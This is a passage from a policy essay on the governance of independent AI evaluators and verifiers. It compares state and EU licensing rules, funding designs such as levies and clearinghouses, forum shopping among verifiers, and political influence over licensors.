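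Nearly all of these grounds concern the auditor's conduct, and an auditor could have a clean record on all of them and still reach the wrong conclusion. Of the enacted laws, Connecticut's pilot comes closest to judging verifiers by their accuracy. The state's commissioner of consumer protection could revoke an IVO's approval if a model it verified caused the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to guard against, and that harm exposed a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. The commissioner could also revoke approval if the verification process was ineffective or misleading.

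Like AIUC's insurers, the state will learn about common failures much sooner than about rare disasters. The department must evaluate the programme by the end of 2028, which is probably too soon to show whether an IVO missed a rare but catastrophic risk.

The licensor could learn more by repeating some of the work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. California's law requires each IVO to report annually on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, but does not require the agency to re-check any evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the licensor review a mix of random cases, important cases and cases that drew credible complaints. An IVO whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense.

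### What a certificate is worth in court

The enacted laws give certified developers much less protection from lawsuits than Dean Ball's scheme for private governance would. In California, a developer sued over harm can cite an audit carried out under an identified standard, though the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. In Connecticut, a developer can use its verification only against private claims for injury or property damage that concern a risk the IVO had covered. It cannot use the verification against the state, and it cannot use it at all if it acted recklessly or misled the IVO.

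These limits preserve some of the scepticism that restrains certifiers in Lerner and Tirole's model. A lawyer for the injured person could tell the jury that the IVO had passed every model it examined. A developer that expects to be cross-examined on its certificate therefore has some reason to hire a respected verifier. This depends on the lawyer being able to find out the IVO's pass rate, which California's rules on annual reports do not require the IVO to publish.

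### The European Union's approach

The EU is developing its own requirements for outside evaluators of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The requirements cover models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could cause widespread harm. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that the code of practice accompanying the EU's AI Act sets out when independent assessments are required. Signing the code is voluntary.

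The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, reports on a workshop about a proposed scoring system. The Commission's AI Office would score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence and have expertise in the particular risk. A score can give more information than a licence, because it can show that an evaluator is excellent on biological risk but somewhat dependent on one client. The Office would still have to decide how low an independence score could be before a high skill score no longer made up for it. Averaging the two would be a mistake, since skill does not help if the evaluator softens the report.

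Experts from 19 organisations attended the workshop. The AI Office had chosen them partly for their experience of evaluating such models, so some were probably commenting on rules that would later apply to them. Participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may change.

The Commission can also evaluate models itself and appoint outside experts to help. The developer does not choose the evaluator, which is a stronger safeguard than any in the American state laws. A draft regulation of March 2026 would also let the Commission inspect a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and make the developer switch off logging that could reveal what the evaluators were testing.

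The draft's rules on the experts' own conflicts were weaker. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared them with those of other EU agencies in a consultation response, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Uuk found that the draft covered only the previous 12 months, told the Commission only to take ties into account, and did not require experts to declare their conflicts. The EU's medicines agency bars experts who worked in the drug industry in the previous three years, and its food safety agency requires declarations covering the previous five.

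Uuk proposed adapting the medicines rule. He would let people come straight from AI companies until August 2028, because so few others could do the work, and then tighten the limits on past ties. In the meantime, experts would have to give up their current ties, publish their interests and wait 12 months before joining a developer. This seems a sensible response to the shortage of expertise, because it admits evaluators who may have learned something useful in the industry while restricting their return to it.

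### Following a payment to the evaluator

Three proposals describe how a common fund could pay evaluators. They are easiest to compare using an example in which a developer owes $10 million for a year's outside evaluation.

In California or Illinois, a developer can choose its verifier and pay it directly. The developer can pressure verifiers when it chooses one, and again when the contract comes up for renewal.

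Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay assessors through an industry fund instead of directly. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so a company that spent $20 billion would contribute $10 million. An independent non-profit would choose the assessor and pay it from the fund. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

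This would end the direct commercial tie, but the companies would still have a lot of influence over the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies under assessment, should convene the founders and provide the initial funding. Contributions would be voluntary, so a developer could leave after a harsh report, and the fund's administrators would know this when they chose the next assessor. Koivula and Tlaie also propose sanctions for companies that retaliate, but a voluntary fund could probably do little to a member that was ready to leave.

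The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would give the intermediary's job to a new federal body. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit. Our developer's $10 million would go to the clearinghouse, and the developer would not know in advance which auditor would receive it. But the fee is "opt-in", so the developer could decline to take part. Congress could make the fee compulsory, as it did for FASB, or make participation a condition of something developers want, such as government contracts.

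Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory and collect it in advance. A fund administrator would sit inside the licensing body but have separate governance, and neither developers nor IVOs could help run it. IVOs would compete for each job by submitting plans. A committee with fixed terms and recusal rules would check that each plan was technically adequate before comparing prices. The winner would receive its share of the $10 million at agreed stages, such as when it delivered its evidence, and no payment would depend on whether the findings were favorable.

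They would also keep a reserve to pay for repeating disputed or important tests, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto the repeats. This is the part of the design most worth copying, because an evaluator that knows somebody may repeat its tests has a reason to be careful, even if it hopes for more work from the same industry.

| Design | Must the developer pay? | Who picks the evaluator? | Where the developer can still apply pressure |
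|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | In Illinois, yes; in California, no | The developer | The choice of evaluator, and its renewal |
| Industry fund | No | A non-profit | Threatening to leave; the fund's founding rules |
| Federal clearinghouse | No, it opts in | The clearinghouse | Declining to take part; lobbying over accreditation |
| Compulsory fund | Yes | A committee | Lobbying over fees; comments on each contract; disputes over access |

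In every design, money passes through a person or body that a developer can try to influence. A compulsory fund moves that influence from a private contract to public decisions about fees and rules, where other people can see it and object. It would also be expensive to set up. Besides the fund, Kalkar and colleagues want a licensor, bodies to certify individual evaluators and test their methods, and an arbitrator for disputes over access. Many of these do not exist, and together they could employ more people than the evaluators they oversee.

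Britain has a simpler arrangement in finance. Its Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a firm by an outside expert and choose the expert itself, while the firm pays. An AI regulator with the same power could stop developers from choosing their own evaluators without first setting up a fund. The developer would still pay the evaluator, but the evaluator would depend on the regulator for future work.

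A large gift is not an adequate substitute for a levy. Meta paid $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund its Oversight Board, which hears appeals over what users may post. The trust was meant to last six years and has since needed more money from Meta. A body funded this way is quite secure in its first year, but has more reason to consider its donor's interests as the money runs out.

### What a small levy would raise

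The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. A levy of 0.1%, or one dollar in every thousand, would therefore raise

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year,

which is about seven times METR's revenue in 2024.

A levy on the previous year's actual sales would raise less. Annualised revenue scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year, so it overstates a fast-growing company's sales over the past year. If combined annualised revenue had doubled steadily from $50 billion to $100 billion over 12 months, actual sales would have been about $72 billion and the levy would have raised $72 million.

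Kalkar and colleagues cite an average gap of about two months between the leading laboratories' releases, or six releases per company each year. The money available for each release would then be:

| Amount raised | Two companies, 12 releases | Six companies, 36 releases |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $8.3 million | $2.8 million |
| $72 million | $6.0 million | $2.0 million |

The last column assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic pay for everyone, which is too pessimistic because the other four would also owe something. Even at the lowest figure, if the fund kept back 40% for re-checks, training and administration, it would have $1.2 million left for each release. If an evaluator costs $400,000 a year including overheads (an invented figure), this would pay for three person-years per release, or 12 people for three months, compared with the four days SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra.

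To cover 36 releases, the fund would need 108 full-time evaluators, more than three times METR's staff of about 30. So even a very small levy could probably pay for more evaluators than the field can now supply, and it would make sense to spend a good part of the money on training evaluators for the first few years. Evaluators would also need a separate legal right to time with a model before its release, because the fund could not buy that access.

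Koivula and Tlaie's formula would raise a similar amount. They estimate that 0.05% of capital spending would be between $10 million and $50 million per company, or $60 million to $300 million from six. A levy on capital spending might collect little from a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company, while a levy on revenue would miss a laboratory that is training a dangerous model but has nothing to sell yet. A law could charge the higher of the two amounts.

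### Competition between licensed verifiers

Licensing does not end forum shopping if developers can choose among the licensees. Connecticut's pilot makes forum shopping unnecessarily easy because each applicant proposes its own definition of an acceptable level of risk, along with its own measures and targets. The commissioner can reject an applicant whose targets are too weak, but if the state approves five organisations with different definitions, a developer can compare them before deciding where to apply.

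Developers could gain from having a choice even if every verifier were equally strict and completely honest. Evaluations involve some luck. Suppose that a certain model ought to fail, and that each verifier has a 10% chance of passing it by mistake. If the developer can try n verifiers in confidence and publish only a pass, and their mistakes are independent, its chance of getting a certificate is

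1 − 0.9ⁿ.

That is 10% with one verifier, 19% with two and 41% with five. Arena's private tests gave developers a similar advantage. A licensor could remove most of this advantage by assigning the verifier, or by requiring every IVO to register each evaluation before it starts. California's registry will list auditors but not the audits they begin. The Illinois text requires a developer to publish the report it receives, but not to disclose that it dismissed another auditor before that auditor finished the work.

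Shared criteria would also help. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a set of interviews by Fathom, the non-profit that campaigns for IVOs, Chowdhury says she works with the client to define what "good" means in every evaluation she does. This may make the test more relevant, because a client often understands the use of its product better than any outsider, but it also gives the client a say in the pass mark. A licensor that checks an IVO's staff, finances and records could miss a weak test that was carried out correctly.

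As Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", with thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A high threshold protects developers from arbitrary intervention. But a developer could then accept any amount of criticism in a report as long as the evaluator did not use those words, so its pressure on the evaluator could concentrate on that one judgement.

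### Who influences the licensor

A licensor needs technical advice, and California's law requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. As at MLCommons, competition between the companies does little to prevent a standard that all of them would find easy to meet. The agency must consult consumer and labour groups only "as appropriate". The law would be better if it also guaranteed them places in the working groups.

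Advocates of licensing can also influence the system. Fathom proposed SB 813, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). It has also given money to AVERI, which promotes the auditing of AI companies. Having spent years promoting IVOs, Fathom may be slow to conclude that they do not work, much as USGBC announced too early that LEED was working. Neither its role in the bill nor its funding of AVERI suggests that Fathom wants lenient verifiers.

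A licensor may also hesitate to revoke an approval, its main sanction. If Connecticut approves five IVOs and later revokes one approval, it loses a fifth of its verifiers, and perhaps the only one with the right expertise. A licensor should therefore have lesser penalties, such as pausing new assignments or making an IVO repeat a test, both of which Kalkar and colleagues propose.

A government can also change the licensor's purpose. The FRONTIER AI Act would give licensing to the US Commerce Department, which in 2025 turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 NIST, the department's standards agency, removed "safety" from the name of the institute's former consortium of more than 280 organisations. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that the consortium will now focus on measuring AI, encouraging its adoption and promoting innovation, and that its aims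 include fostering the use of American AI systems. An agency that has to both promote American AI and license its verifiers would have a conflict of interest similar to GBCI's.

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers are entitled to set priorities, and a narrower remit may have helped the staff test for those security risks well, but anyone relying on the institute to examine bias had no say in the change.

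These changes affected what the institutes studied, and they show that a government can redirect such a body quickly. Developers who dislike a line of questioning may find it easier to lobby for a new mandate than to influence individual evaluators. The changes do not show that either institute altered a finding, and some of the American work has continued under the new name, including groups on testing methods and on chemical and biological security.

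The Federation of American Scientists argues that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have made federal agencies less independent. The first ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies when a law is unclear, and the second concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The Federation still wants a federal clearinghouse, with private auditors doing the technical work. This would somewhat reduce politicians' influence over individual findings, but they could still influence the rules for choosing auditors.

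Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the licensor need not be a government body, which could protect it from political shifts and government pay limits. The PCAOB is a non-profit, but its chairs have twice left after a change of president, which suggests that non-profit status is not enough. Fixed terms, a guaranteed income and limited grounds for dismissal would matter more.

The January 2026 version of California's SB 813 would have created a dedicated AI Standards and Safety Commission, but the final law gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, whose head the governor appoints. Having several licensors offers some protection, since no single election could change the policies of California, Connecticut and the federal government together. The federal discussion draft could remove part of that protection by overriding state laws.

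### What polls say about IVOs

Fathom ran the polls that asked Americans about IVOs by name. According to Kalkar and colleagues, its 2025 figures show that 67% had a positive impression of the idea and 70% considered IVOs "an important first step" in making AI safe. When Fathom asked who should develop guardrails for AI, 56% trusted independent experts to do it.

Fathom wants legislators to adopt IVOs, so these results deserve some caution. Few respondents can have known much about IVOs before the interview, so their answers must have depended heavily on how the question described IVOs. They might have answered differently if the description had mentioned that the developer may choose and pay the IVO.

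A 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University, which has no obvious stake in IVOs, found that about nine in ten Americans supported guardrails for AI, and that 86% favoured compulsory "independent safety standards" for developers even if these slowed AI progress. This makes it unlikely that Fathom invented the demand for outside checks. But respondents were endorsing independence in general, and might not accept that a particular IVO was independent.

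People who work in the field are more doubtful about clients paying their auditors. Patrick Sullivan, of the compliance firm A-LIGN, told Fathom that there would "always be the perception of loss of impartiality" when clients pay, so he wanted accreditors to oversee the auditors. A more useful poll would show three groups of respondents the same favourable report and ask whether they believed it. It would tell one group that the developer had hired the IVO, another that a public fund had assigned it, and the third nothing about payment.
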